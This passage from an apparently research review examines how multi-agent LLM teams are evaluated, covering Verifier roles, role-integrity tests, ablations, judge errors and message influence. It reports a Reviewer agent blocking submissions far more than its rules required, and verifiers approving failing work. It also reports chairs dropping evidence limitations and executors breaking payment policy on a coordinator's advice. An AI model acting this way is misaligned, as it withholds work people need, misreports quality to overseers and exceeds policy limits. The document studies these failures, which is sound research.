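Part of this pattern would appear even if teams had no effect. Each task had only about one and a half runs per condition, and scores vary by chance, so the tasks with the lowest Solo scores will include many on which Solo was unlucky. A second set of runs with the same single agent would, on average, also seem to "help" on those tasks and "hurt" on the ones where Solo had been lucky. Sorting the tasks by one set of Solo runs and comparing the team with another set would remove this effect.

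The comparison between models has a different problem, which is that a higher score in a team than in Solo may not come from teamwork. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 7.8% in Solo and 27.8% in a team, but it also passed 27.8% in the Restricted condition, where it worked alone and without the specification. GPT-5.4 did better in Restricted (35.6%) than in a team (27.8%). Both models' low Solo scores therefore need explaining.

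People did not verify well under these rules either. In 11 sessions where three humans filled the roles, the Verifier approved the work every time, but the submissions met only 60% of the grader's checks on average. In surveys, the same participants rated the Verifier's value at 3.75 out of 5, so asking team members whether a role is useful evidently can't replace measuring what it does.

### Changing what a senior agent receives

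A Verifier's work is fairly easy to score because a grader can tell whether the answer was right. Many agents have duties with no right answer to check against. For example, a senior agent that turns its subordinates' reports into a decision should weigh their arguments, but it might reach the same decision by counting votes.

In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by keeping the case the same and changing one aspect of the subordinates' reports. They define "role integrity" as whether an agent keeps to its role's responsibilities when it uses such reports, and they test three duties, each taken from a real institution. They ran eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, through more than 12,000 episodes. One prompt gave only the role and the task, and another added a list of duties.

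The duty to weigh comes from academic peer review. An area chair reads a paper with four reviews and makes a recommendation, and a program chair decides. In the control version, three detailed reviews favour the conference's actual decision and one vague review opposes it. In the other version, three vague reviews oppose it and one detailed review favours it. With the plain prompt, the program chairs followed the vague majority in 48% of cases, ranging from 20% for Claude Opus 5 to 71% for GLM-5.3.

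Some of those chairs may have honestly disagreed with the conference's decision, so Xie and colleagues also gave the models the paper without reviews. The models then went against the real decision 31% of the time. The vague majority therefore accounts for about 17 percentage points of the overall figure, none of Opus 5's and 47 points of GLM-5.3's.

Listing the duties cut the rate at which chairs followed the majority from 48% to 28%. In the control version, their agreement with the detailed majority also fell, from 99% to 91%. The gap between the two versions grew from 51 points to 63, so the chairs became more discerning, but by 12 points rather than 20.

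It is also unclear whether following the vague majority was a mistake. Two machine-learning annotators checked the reviews of four papers and found the lone dissenter's individual points accurate more often than the majority's. Yet one annotator judged the majority's side better grounded on all four papers, and the other on three. Detailed reviews are not always correct, but four papers are too few to settle the question.

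The duty to verify comes from the US Supreme Court. The researchers planted a false procedural fact in one lawyer's argument, such as what the lower court had decided, and left the correct fact in the case record. Only 2.9% of rulings repeated the error as true. With the plain prompt, 9% of rulings identified and rejected the error, while most just stated the correct fact. The list of duties raised the share that identified and rejected the error to 25%. The cases are real, so the models may have remembered the facts without checking the record, a possibility that testing with invented cases would rule out.

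In the test of the duty to relay, the agent chairs a UK parliamentary inquiry and reports what witnesses said. Two witnesses each make a claim with two limitations, such as a small sample or coverage of only one region. With the plain prompt, chairs left out both limitations for 47% of the claims they cited. The rate ranged from 20% for Claude Opus 5 to 65% for GLM-5.3-Flash. The list of duties reduced the overall rate to 33%. Leaving out only one limitation did not count as a failure, so chairs dropped more limitations than these figures show.

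Xie and colleagues average the three success rates into one score, which ranges from 0.55 to 0.86 with the plain prompt. The separate rates are more informative than the average, because every model did well on verification and the models differed mainly on the other two duties. General ability did not reliably predict the score. GLM-5.3 ranked third of the eight models on an index of general capability but last on role integrity.

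The subordinates' reports were written in advance, so the senior agents could not ask questions or request a revision. The tests show how a senior agent handles a fixed set of reports, which may differ from how it would manage a live team.

### Errors in the graders and judges

The 49.4% figure depends on TeamBench's automatic grader being correct. If the grader rejected good work, the Verifiers that approved it were right. Kim and colleagues audited 90 tasks and found a solution that the grader accepts for only 58. On the 57 tasks that passed the whole audit, Verifiers approved 38.7% of the submissions that the grader rejected. The problem therefore remains, but the pooled figure may be too high. The grader could still be wrong on the 57 tasks, since it can accept one good solution and reject another.

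How a checker is made also affects whether it tends to reject good work or accept bad work. *Veritas* (2026) had AI agents write checking programs for 33 command-line tasks, and most of the systems it tested wrongly rejected more than half of the reference solutions (missing verdicts counted as errors). The official tests mostly erred by accepting bad work. If TeamBench's grader errs the same way, its errors do not account for the mistakes attributed to the Verifiers.

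Measurements that use language models as judges can have the same weakness as the Verifier. Kim and colleagues asked three models to judge 285 runs. When the models could see the grader's verdict, their agreement with one another was 0.74 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the verdict hidden, it fell to 0.07. Gemini-3 Flash passed 53% of the runs, while the grader had passed 14%. The same concern applies to the role scores from Maliha and colleagues, who acknowledge that their automated judge may be biased. It also applies to Dietrich's comparison of advocates, which used Mistral Large as the judge and found Mistral Large more faithful to the charitable role than Claude Sonnet, 67% to 39%.

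Xie and colleagues made their model judge quote the passage behind each label and compared its labels with those of three human annotators. In the court cases, text matching would have counted 396 errors as adopted, while the model judge counted 111. Most of the difference came from rulings that quoted the error to reject it. For the parliamentary reports, the judge agreed reasonably well with the majority of the annotators, but the annotators often disagreed with one another. On the same sample, one found that 14% of cited claims had lost both limitations and another found 85%. This disagreement also makes the benefit of listing the chair's duties uncertain. It is 14 points by the model judge's labels, 8 by the human majority's and zero by one annotator's.

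## Removing a role to see what it contributes

An agent can do its assigned job faithfully without making the team any better. Researchers test whether the job matters through ablation, which means removing or disabling a component, role or channel, rerunning the same tasks and comparing the scores. Kim and colleagues did this by running their teams without a Verifier.

Such a comparison is easy to misread if something else changed along with the role. *Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls a component "load-bearing" only if removing or altering it reproducibly lowers performance when both versions of the system have the same budgets of calls and information. The paper applies this definition separately to producing an answer and to repairing a wrong one, because a role might matter for only one of these.

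Requiring an effect to be reproducible rules out many results. *Insights Generator* (2026) describes an agent system that analyses other agents' logs. When its developers removed four components one at a time, with the analysis budget fixed at $50 per round, only one removal changed the score by more than the ordinary variation between runs.

### What counts as removing an agent

Researchers can delete an agent, replace its output with a placeholder, swap the model behind it, or keep the agent and delete only the text that describes its role. The choice can change which agents seem important. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied teams in which an orchestrator hands out subtasks and assembles the final answer. Deleting agents made a few, above all the orchestrator, look far more important than the rest, because the team cannot run without an orchestrator. Swapping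 models while keeping every role spread importance much more evenly. On a Minecraft planning benchmark, evenness was 0.58 for deletion and 0.93 for swapping, where 1 means all agents matter equally.

It also matters whether researchers actually run the team with an agent removed. Some save money by asking a language model to estimate how the smaller team would have done. Lu and colleagues checked such estimates against real runs on the Minecraft benchmark and found them wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because the model predicted success where the smaller team failed.

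In some ablations, another agent takes over the missing job. *PublicAgent* (2025) tested a system for analysing open data by removing one specialist at a time and having the orchestrator do that specialist's work. When the analysis agent was removed, judges preferred the full system in 76% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the model. This shows that a specialist does the analysis better than the orchestrator, but not how much worse the results would be if no agent did it.

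Deleting an agent also changes what later agents read. Without a Planner, the Executor has no plan to read, and it may do worse than it would with a mediocre one. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Trace Is the State* that this shift does not shrink as researchers add more runs. They conclude that ablation measures the value of an agent's presence, not the value of the message it wrote. A developer needs the value of the Planner's presence to decide whether to keep it, but not to judge a particular plan.

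*From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) replaces a disabled agent's output with a placeholder marking it as unavailable. As a control, the agent does its usual job but changes the style of its output. If the change of style did as much damage as the placeholder, the missing content would not explain the damage.

### Matching calls, context and feedback

A team of three usually makes more model calls than a single agent, so removing an agent may also reduce computation. But the extra calls do not always improve results. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) reports no clear advantage for a team that used 1.8 times as many calls per task as a single agent.

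Telling agents about a limit is not enough to match budgets. In *Global Coherence*, teams told to share a limit of 20 commands exceeded it in all five runs, and in four out of five when they could also see a live count. They stayed within the limit only when the software refused the 21st command.

An experimenter who removes a role can accidentally remove context and feedback too. Test results, tool outputs and verdicts often reach an agent through slots in the same template that describes its role. If the experimenter replaces that template with a generic prompt, those slots may disappear. The team then loses information as well as roles, even though it has as many agents and calls as before.

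### Deleting the role prompts

Yang and colleagues designed their experiment with this problem in mind. Each team has a Planner, an Executor and a Reviewer, which act in that order and all use the same model. One pass through the three is a cycle, and a run has at most six cycles. At the end of each cycle, the Reviewer approves or declines the current answer.

If the Reviewer approves the answer, the team submits it to an evaluator that has the solution. The run ends if the answer is right. Otherwise, the evaluator sends back a verdict and a hint. It can see the solution when writing the hint but is instructed not to reveal it. If the Reviewer declines, the team starts another cycle without sending the answer to the evaluator. If a team never submits, the evaluator grades its answer once at the end.

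They used three models whose weights are public: gemma-4-31B, gpt-oss-120b and Llama-3.3-70B. All three attempted competition problems from the Omni-MATH benchmark, with 1,600 problems for gemma-4 and gpt-oss and 400 for Llama. The first two also attempted 574 college science problems from SciBench. There were four main conditions:

- Role-structured: each agent has an ordinary role prompt. The Planner must not calculate or state an answer, and the Reviewer should approve only complete answers.
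- Role-free with feedback: all three agents get one generic prompt, which asks for their current best answer. The evaluator's verdict and hint appear in the shared history. The third agent still decides when to submit.
- Role-free, feedback withheld: the agents get the same generic prompt but never see the verdict or the hint.
- Structurally enforced: the agents have roles and must also write in fixed message formats. The Planner's format has no field for an answer.

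Deleting the role prompts mostly ended the division of labour. Yang and colleagues measure this with "functional collapse", the share of first cycles in which all three agents state their own final answer. For every model on Omni-MATH, it was at most 12% with the role prompts and at least 85% without them.

Most of the change came from the Planner. With gemma-4, the Planner never stated an answer when it had its role prompt, but it stated one in 98% of first cycles without it. The Reviewer stated an answer in 78% of first cycles even with its role prompt. The division of labour therefore depended mainly on one prohibition in the Planner's prompt. The generic prompt asks every agent for an answer, which explains some of the collapse. But the Planner's and Executor's messages also had far more numbers in common without roles, which suggests that both agents were doing the same calculations.

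This duplication did not lower first-pass accuracy, the share of problems on which the first graded answer is right. With gemma-4 on Omni-MATH, it was 80.2% with or without roles. Removing the roles barely changed it for Llama and raised it by 5 points for gpt-oss. The roles were therefore not needed to produce an answer on these problems.

The teams differed after a wrong first answer. Recovery is the share of runs with a wrong first answer that nonetheless end with a right one. These are the results for gemma-4 on Omni-MATH:

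| Condition | First answer right | Recovery | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-structured | 80.2% | 22.2% | 84.6% |
| Role-free with feedback | 80.2% | 60.9% | 92.1% |
| Role-free, feedback withheld | 80.2% | 5.1% | 81.3% |

When both teams had access to feedback, the team without roles did much better. Of the 236 problems that both teams first got wrong, the team without roles eventually solved 89 that the other team did not, while the team with roles solved 4 that the other did not. The hints did not simply give the answer away, since at most 2.3% of failing verdicts contained it word for word, and excluding gemma-4's runs with such hints barely changed its recovery rates on Omni-MATH. A hint could still have revealed part of a solution, which Yang and colleagues did not check.

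The role-free team also recovered more often in the other four combinations of model and benchmark. The gap was smaller on SciBench, where gemma-4 recovered 41.9% of the time without roles and 25.4% with them. A repeat of the role-free runs there gave a p-value of 0.052, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

### The Reviewer's right to withhold an answer

The role-free team got more chances to correct itself because it submitted more often. Among gemma-4's Omni-MATH runs with a wrong first answer, the role-structured team submitted 1.27 answers per run and the role-free team 3.20. In 84 of the role-structured team's 316 such runs, the Reviewer approved nothing in six cycles. With Llama, this happened in 205 of 276 runs.

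The Reviewer's prompt explains only part of this caution. It forbids approval in a cycle that has just received a failing verdict, but that rule covers only 19% of the refusals by gemma-4's Reviewer. More than half of the refusals came before the team had submitted anything. In later cycles where the Reviewer was free to approve, it declined 75% of the time, compared with 4% for the third agent in the role-free team, which could also hold back an answer but had no reviewing prompt.

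To test whether this mattered, Yang and colleagues kept the role prompts unchanged but made the software submit the current answer after every cycle, whatever the Reviewer decided. On 400 Omni-MATH problems with gemma-4, recovery rose from 19.8% to 61.3%, and final accuracy from 81.8% to 91.0%. The role-free team's recovery on the same problems was 54.9%. Of the 70 problems that the role-free and forced-submission teams both got wrong at first, each team recovered 7 that the other did not.

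The Reviewer's decisions hardly changed under forced submission. It approved about one answer per failed run either way, but the answers it refused now reached the evaluator too.

This run also lets us check whether the refusals improved answers. If they did, a team that waited for the Reviewer's approval should have submitted better first answers than one that submitted straight away. First-pass accuracy was 77.3% when the team waited and 76.8% when it didn't, so any benefit was too small to detect.

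The Reviewer's effect on this team therefore came largely from its power to block submissions. Blocking one could hardly help under these rules, because a correct answer ended the run, a wrong one returned useful information, and submitting carried no penalty. But in the earlier example with 1,000 tasks, a wrong answer that the Reviewer accepted went straight to the user. The same cautious Reviewer could hinder the team in this experiment and be valuable in a system where approval is final or each evaluation is expensive.

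Yang and colleagues also examined whether the two teams use each verdict equally well. They cut off each role-free run after as many verdicts as the role-structured team had received on the same problem. Across all five combinations of model and benchmark, the difference in recovery shrank to 0.9 points in favour of roles, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 3.3.

That result is weaker than it looks. In 507 of the 998 pairs, the role-structured team received only one verdict, so the shortened role-free run had no chance to recover and the pair tied automatically. Two runs with the same number of verdicts may also receive different amounts of information. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of rejection without details.

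### How deleted feedback reversed the conclusion

With gemma-4 on Omni-MATH, Yang and colleagues' role-structured team and their role-free team without feedback each got 1,284 of 1,600 first answers right. The team with roles corrected 22.2% of its wrong first answers, compared with 5.1% for the team without roles, and finished 54 problems ahead. Because both teams had the same agents, order and call budget, this comparison alone would naturally have suggested that repair depends on roles. Yang and colleagues had planned it as a secondary comparison before collecting data, and they added the role-free team with feedback later.

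The difference arose because the role templates had a field for the evaluator's advice and the generic prompt did not. The role-free team still submitted an answer in almost every cycle, but its agents had no sign that their answer had failed. In 84.5% of its failed runs, the team never changed its answer. Adding the verdict and the hint to the same generic prompts raised recovery from 5.1% to 60.9%.

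Results from the other two models would have been less misleading. For gpt-oss, recovery was 32.4% with roles and 24.7% without roles or feedback, a difference that could be due to chance. For Llama, the figures were 1.4% and 1.5%, because its role-structured team so rarely submitted anything that there was little feedback to remove.

Yang and colleagues recommend an information audit to catch this kind of error. For every condition, the experimenter lists all the inputs that the templates receive during a run, such as verdicts, tool results and shared history. A comparison of roles is matched only if the lists are identical. However, the audit covers only what agents can receive. Teams with equal access may still use it unequally, as the role-structured team did by submitting so rarely.

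The audit should also note which agents receive each input. Yang and colleagues advise sending feedback to every agent that can act on it. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* similarly recommends sending a verifier's feedback directly to the subagents, not just to the agent that delegated the work.

### Enforcing roles through message formats

Kim and colleagues enforced roles with permissions, whereas Yang and colleagues used fixed message formats. These stopped Planners from stating a final answer in the first cycle, but a Planner could still do most of the work without stating the result. A model judged a sample of first cycles with enforced roles and classified 7% to 19% of them as having no real division of labour, depending on which model ran the team.

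The enforced Reviewers approved answers more often. In Llama's team, approvals per failed run rose from 0.32 to 1.84, and recovery rose from 1.4% to 13.9%, close to the role-free team's 14.7%. Recovery also rose for gemma-4 and gpt-oss, but not by enough to rule out chance.

The better recovery did not clearly improve final accuracy, because many runs never finished. When an agent broke the format, the software prompted it to try again, and the run ended once the agent had used up its permitted attempts. Running out of attempts ended 8.0% of gemma-4's runs, 9.9% of gpt-oss's and 17.0% of Llama's. If unfinished runs count as wrong, as the plan required, enforcement changed final accuracy by −2.25 points for gemma-4, −0.5 for gpt-oss and +1.75 for Llama. Only the loss for gemma-4 was statistically significant.

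Dropping the unfinished runs turns all three changes into significant gains of 1.9 to 4.5 points. But it also removes the enforced team's worst failures, so the gains are weak evidence of how well enforcement works.

The enforced Executor also lost access to the shared history, which was part of the problem. In a test on 400 problems per model, restoring the history raised gemma-4's final accuracy by 4.5 points, mostly because fewer runs stopped before finishing, but it did not help gpt-oss.

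An early version of the experiment was flawed because nearly three quarters of the rejected messages had hit the length limit rather than broken a role rule. A message that stops halfway can be acceptable under an ordinary prompt, but a strict format rejects it. Yang and colleagues discarded those runs and doubled the limit.

### Limits of the experiment

The evaluator is outside the team and has the correct answer, so the experiment measures how well teams correct errors that are pointed out to them, not whether they can find their own. Stopping at the first right answer also means that a team can never replace it with a wrong one by revising further. The evaluator ran on gpt-oss-120b, one of the three models under study.

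The findings on recovery are exploratory. Yang and colleagues' main question, fixed in advance, was whether enforcement affects accuracy differently in different models, and they found no significant difference. They designed the forced-submission run and the role-free comparison with feedback later. The forced-submission run is the most direct evidence about the Reviewer's right to withhold, but they ran it only once, with one model on one benchmark.

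The scoring software also had a defect. It graded the last answer a team submitted but recorded the last answer the team held, so a team that found the right answer without submitting it was counted as failing. With gemma-4 on Omni-MATH, the two answers differed in 17% of the runs where the role-structured team's first answer was wrong. Correcting for this changes the comparison at equal numbers of verdicts to a 2.9-point advantage for roles, with an interval from 0.4 to 5.4.

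However, the defect is too small to explain gemma-4's main result. On the 236 problems that both teams first got wrong, the role-free team was ahead by 85 problems, but the software had marked a right answer wrong in only 12 role-structured runs.

In earlier runs on these problems, a single gemma-4 agent with the same cap on calls reached 86.9%, compared with 84.6% for the role-structured team. The single agent also used the evaluator more often, 1.66 times per problem to the team's 1.11. This fits the idea that opportunities for feedback matter, but the two sets of runs came from separate experiments.

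### What ablation can miss

If removing an agent does not lower the score, the agent may have been useless, or another agent may have been able to do the same job. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) gives an extreme example, in which three agents produce the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Removing any one of them leaves the score at 14, so each agent's measured contribution is zero, although removing all three would lose all 14 points. Cummins's example of the two kidneys has the same structure.

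Lu and colleagues found a milder case on WorkBench, a benchmark of office tasks. Two of the five agents had the same role, handling customer records and email, and removing agents one at a time made most of the team look unimportant. A later section explains how removing many different combinations of agents and averaging the results helps with this.

Other agents can also compensate for a missing one by doing extra work. Jiang and colleagues compared removal with a method that traces which agent supplied the content of the final answer. In a medical workflow, removal assigned 15% of the total importance to the agent that gathered the facts of the case and 78% to the agent that recommended what to do next. Tracing assigned them 39% and 22%. Jiang and colleagues say that removal becomes less reliable when later agents can reconstruct what is missing. The tracing percentages are not a ground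 truth either, since they depend on a language model's judgement.

Researchers have met the same difficulty inside single neural networks. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) measured how much the contributions of later layers change when an earlier layer is disabled. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) points out that if such changes fully compensate for a disabled component, it is unclear whether that component was irrelevant or important but replaceable.

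Apparent repair may come from opposition that existed before the damage, rather than from a reaction to it. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), some later parts of a network push against an earlier part in normal operation, and deleting the earlier part releases that opposition. In an agent team, the messages may help to distinguish the two cases. If the Executor starts writing plans only after the Planner has gone, it is probably compensating.

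Ablation also can't distinguish a poor component from a good one whose output the others don't use. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared a Planner, Executor and Reviewer pipeline with a group of peers who discussed a shared answer. When the pipeline's Reviewer warned of an error, it was right 86.1% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the peers. But its useful criticism changed the next answer only 33.6% of the time, while the peers' did so 93.5% of the time. Removing this Reviewer might barely lower the team's accuracy, even though it is good at finding errors. Putting its comments directly into the Executor's working context closed part of the gap, but requiring the Executor to acknowledge them lowered accuracy.

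An ablation also shows a role's effect only on the outcomes it measures. In a medical team that Lu and colleagues examined, replacing the model behind the Safety Reviewer lowered diagnostic accuracy by only 1 point but lowered an ethics score by 8. Replacing the Specialist's model lowered accuracy slightly and raised the ethics score by 6 points.

The effect of a role that matters only after an error can be hard to see in average accuracy. On Omni-MATH, gemma-4 got about four in five first answers right, so a 38.7-point difference in recovery from errors led to only a 7.5-point difference in final accuracy. If 98% of first answers had been right, the same difference in recovery would have changed final accuracy by less than a point.

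Reporting results separately for runs with a wrong first answer avoids this dilution, but removing a role may change which first answers are wrong. The two teams' results may then cover different problems, some harder than others. Comparing the teams only on problems that both got wrong at first avoids this mismatch, but it leaves out problems that only one team got wrong at first.

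## Changing messages to see what one component passes to another

Deleting the Planner removes its message, its model calls and its turn in the conversation at once. To see what effect the message has, researchers can leave the Planner running and change only what the Executor receives.

Suppose a developer shuffles the Reviewer's verdicts among the 1,000 tasks in the earlier example. The team still gets 380 rejections, but each task now has a verdict on another task's answer, and accuracy falls from 76.8% to the 60% that the Executor scores alone.

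### Signalling and listening

A message can carry information without affecting its receiver. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) calls it positive signalling when a message statistically depends on what its sender observed or did, and positive listening when a message changes the receiver's behaviour. If a Reviewer's comments reliably separate right answers from wrong ones, but the Executor submits the same answer whatever the comments are, there is positive signalling without positive listening. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) points out that positive listening doesn't show that a message helped, since any change in behaviour counts.

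Lowe and colleagues found signalling without listening in small neural networks that played two-player games. Each round had new random payoffs, and the players exchanged symbols before they moved. After training, a player's symbols partly predicted its own next move, with a score of 0.20, where 0 means no relation. The researchers then trained other players while replacing every symbol with a random one before delivery. The symbols a player chose never reached the other player, yet the score was again 0.20. This happened because each player chose its symbols and moves using shared layers of one network, so its symbols carried information about its move. When symbols and moves were chosen by separate networks, the score fell to 0.03.

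Logs can also fail to reveal that one agent is using another's messages. Suppose one player always truthfully announces its move, and the other picks the best reply. The best reply depends on the payoffs, so over many games with random payoffs, each reply follows each announcement equally often. The logs show no correlation between announcements and replies, although the second player uses the announcement every time. Detecting this requires changing the message within a single game and checking whether the reply changes.

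Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned that idea into a causal measure:

influence = D_KL[ p(a | m, s) ‖ p(a | s) ]

Here m is the message sent, s is the receiver's situation and a is its next action. The second distribution averages over the messages that the sender might have sent instead, and D_KL measures how far apart the two distributions are. Suppose the Reviewer is equally likely to write "redo" or "fine", and the Executor redoes its answer 90% of the time after "redo" and 10% of the time after "fine". The average is 50%, so each message has an influence of 0.53 bits. If the Executor redid half its answers after either message, the influence would be zero.

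Jaques and colleagues rewarded agents for influencing others through messages. They argued that such influence had to be useful to the receivers, which learned only from their own rewards and could ignore worthless messages. The agents that others influenced most also tended to earn more, which fits this argument. But the argument depends on receivers learning this way, and developers rarely train a language model on the mistakes of the specific agent whose messages it will read. Experiments described below show that wrong messages often override right answers.

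### Agents that pass vectors instead of text

In some newer teams, agents exchange internal vectors of their networks instead of text, on the theory that these hold more than the words an agent would have written. Nobody can read such a message in a log, so finding out whether the receiver uses it takes an experiment. Zhang and Emu (2027), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (released in July 2026), audited a method called LatentMAS. Its sender hands over the vectors that a model stores as it processes text, known as the key-value cache. They kept the receiver's prompt and all later computation fixed and supplied one of four messages:

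- None: the receiver works alone.
- From another example: the same sender produced the message for a different question in the same benchmark. Its length is similar.
- Self-generated: the receiver produces the message itself, through the same interface and with as much computation.
- Current: the sender produced the message for the question at hand.

Comparing the receiver's results with and without the current message gives the total effect of the channel. Comparing its results with a message from another example to those with no message shows the effect of having any such message. Comparing the current message with one from another example isolates the effect of content specific to the question, and comparing it with one the receiver generated itself shows what a separate sender adds.

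Zhang and Emu used these comparisons for accuracy. To test listening, they also compared the receiver's predicted probabilities for the next token. To test signalling, they checked whether one can tell from the vectors if the sender's own answer is right.

The total effect on accuracy splits exactly into two parts, because the score with another example's message cancels out:

current − none = (other − none) + (current − other)

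They used two sizes of the open model Qwen3. These are the results in percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and MATH-500, a set of competition problems:

| Model and benchmark | Total effect | Any such message | Specific content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
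| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

The channel has almost no total effect on the 4B model's GSM8K score. But a message about the wrong question lowers the score by 6.17 points, and replacing it with one about the right question raises the score by 5.17. On MATH-500, the channel raises the same model's score by 15 points, and 8.33 of those points remain when the message is about a different problem.

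The samples are small. The 4B model attempted 60 MATH-500 problems once each, so its 15-point gain is nine problems, five due to having any such message and four to the message's specific content. The 95% interval for the effect of the specific content is 0.4 to 12.5 points. The GSM8K result for this model is more reliable, since it comes from 100 questions with three runs each and both effects differ significantly from zero. The opposite signs for the 8B model come from only 60 questions with two runs each.

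The split also depends on the replacement message. A message about another arithmetic problem contains that problem's numbers, which might mislead the receiver. If they do, part of the 6.17-point loss comes from those numbers and would not occur with the current message. The 5.17-point gain is then too large by the same amount, so the total is still correct.

The separate sender's contribution is harder to interpret. With the 8B model on MATH-500, the sender's message beat the self-generated one by 10 points (interval 2.5 to 20), and Zhang and Emu conclude that a separate agent can add value. However, 10 points is also the channel's total effect, so the self-generated message was no better than no message. A message from the sender about the wrong problem also beat the self-generated one, by about 8 points, so most of the sender's benefit did not depend on its message being about the right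 problem. Perhaps its messages share a style of reasoning that helps on any competition problem, or lead to shorter answers that fit within the 2,048-token limit.

How much a message changed the probabilities for the receiver's first token also did not predict whether the message was useful. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose even in runs where those probabilities hardly changed, and on GSM8K they often changed a lot without any gain in accuracy.

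### How one agent's output spreads

In larger teams, a message can pass through several agents before it affects the answer. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, force one agent to produce a different output and check whether the team's final answer changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The Counterfactual Agent Propagation Effect (CAPE) of agent i is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. A second measure, the Total Counterfactual Topology Effect (TCTE), covers the whole network:

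TCTE = (1/N) Σ CAPE_i / √d_i

N is the number of agents, and d_i is the number of links agent i has. Dividing by √d_i gives less weight to agents with many links, which one would expect to be influential anyway.

Shen and colleagues tested a team of six GPT-3.5 agents with different roles on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They rewrote one agent's prompt to make it give a wrong answer on 500 questions that the team had answered correctly. They also put the right answer into one agent's prompt for 500 questions that the team had got wrong. They repeated this for networks ranging from a chain, where each agent passes its output only to the next, to a full network that links every pair.

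Denser networks spread both errors and correct insights more. TCTE for errors was up to 19% lower in the chain than in the full network, and TCTE for correct answers was 10.5% higher in the full network than in the chain. Accuracy was highest at moderate density.

The weighting understates these differences. In a full network of six agents, each agent has five links and a weight of 0.45, while in a chain each has one or two links and a weight of at least 0.71. If the formula counts links this way, the chain could score below the full network only if its answers changed at least a third less often.

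Moderate density has a modest advantage. Shen and colleagues later compared networks of GPT-4o agents on six benchmarks. A random network averaged 85.3%, a chain 84.5% and a full network 82.2%, though the chain beat the random network on GSM8K.

Both experiments also measure how readily a team adopts what one member asserts, which is different from how well it tells correct messages from wrong ones. That ability depends on the difference between how often the network adopts correct messages and how often it adopts wrong ones, as with the Reviewer's two rejection rates. Adding links raised both adoption rates. Shen and colleagues suggest giving more links to accurate agents and fewer to error-prone ones, which could raise the rate for correct messages without raising the rate for wrong ones, if someone knows which agents are accurate.

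### Removing one link at a time

An experimenter can also block an agent's message to one receiver and leave all other links open. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, use this method to explain networks that other software designed. They run the team five times with each link and five times without it, and the link's main score is the drop in average success without it. If the team succeeds in four of the five runs with the link and two of the five without it, the drop is 0.4. They count a negative drop as zero and give some credit to links whose removal makes the final answers less consistent.

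Li and colleagues offer the smaller network formed by the highest-scoring links as an explanation of the original. Testing every link is slow, so they train a small model on 40 questions per benchmark to predict which links and agents to keep in a new network.

With three quarters of the links removed and all agents kept, average accuracy over six benchmarks was 90.1%, compared with 89.6% for the full design. The choice of links matters, because removing links at random usually lowered accuracy. Removing the chosen three quarters saved only 5% of the tokens, since every agent still did its own reasoning. Removing a quarter of the links and a fifth of the agents saved 25% of the tokens and raised accuracy to 90.7%. Removing two fifths of the agents lowered accuracy on a coding benchmark by 6.5 points.

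The score of a single link on a single question is noisy. Suppose a team solves a question 60% of the time with or without a link. In five independent runs with the link and five without it, the team will do better with the link about 37% of the time by chance, and the useless link will get a positive score. Because negative drops are counted as zero, these errors don't average out. Training on many links should reduce the problem but may not remove it.

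Scoring links one at a time makes duplicate links look useless, just as removing agents one at a time does with duplicate agents. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they do not test combinations, and they rely on running the smaller network as a check.

That check shows that the smaller network is sufficient, but not how the original team reached its answers. The original agents may have used the removed links, while the agents in the smaller network, reading different messages, may have found another way. This distinction matters for explaining why a particular run succeeded, but not for saving tokens.

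### Did the receiver use the content?

If changing a message changes the outcome, the receiver may have used what the message contained. But the outcome might also have changed by chance, because a message was present, whatever its content, or because the replacement was strange.

Zhu (2026), in *SwarmSafe-Delta*, tested teams in which two specialists and a coordinator advise an Executor on simulated office tasks, such as approving a payment. The Executor chooses once among three actions: check the requirements and then proceed, proceed directly, or do nothing. Zhu's software carries out the chosen action in two versions of the task, one where a requirement such as an approval is missing and one where it is in place. The coordinator's message stays fixed. The Executor receives either that message, a neutral text in the same format as a placebo, or nothing. These are the results for 48 tasks,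 with four models and five repetitions:

| Executor receives | Breaks policy when a requirement is missing | Completes the task when nothing is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator's message | 21.4% | 96.5% |
| Neutral text | 5.0% | 65.9% |
| Nothing | 1.0% | 55.9% |

Violations rise by 20.3 points from the first row to the last, and 16.4 of those points depend on what the coordinator wrote. The other 4 or so also appear with the neutral text, which seems to make the Executor more likely to act. Someone who compared only those two rows would wrongly attribute the whole rise to the coordinator's advice.

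A follow-up with 959 of the coordinators' messages shows that they could increase or prevent policy violations, depending on their advice. When the coordinator recommended proceeding directly, the Executor broke the policy in 218 of 219 cases, compared with 21 when it got neutral text instead. When the coordinator recommended checking first, the Executor broke the policy in none of 713 cases, compared with 39 with neutral text. This analysis is exploratory because Zhu sorted the messages after seeing earlier results, but the differences are very large.

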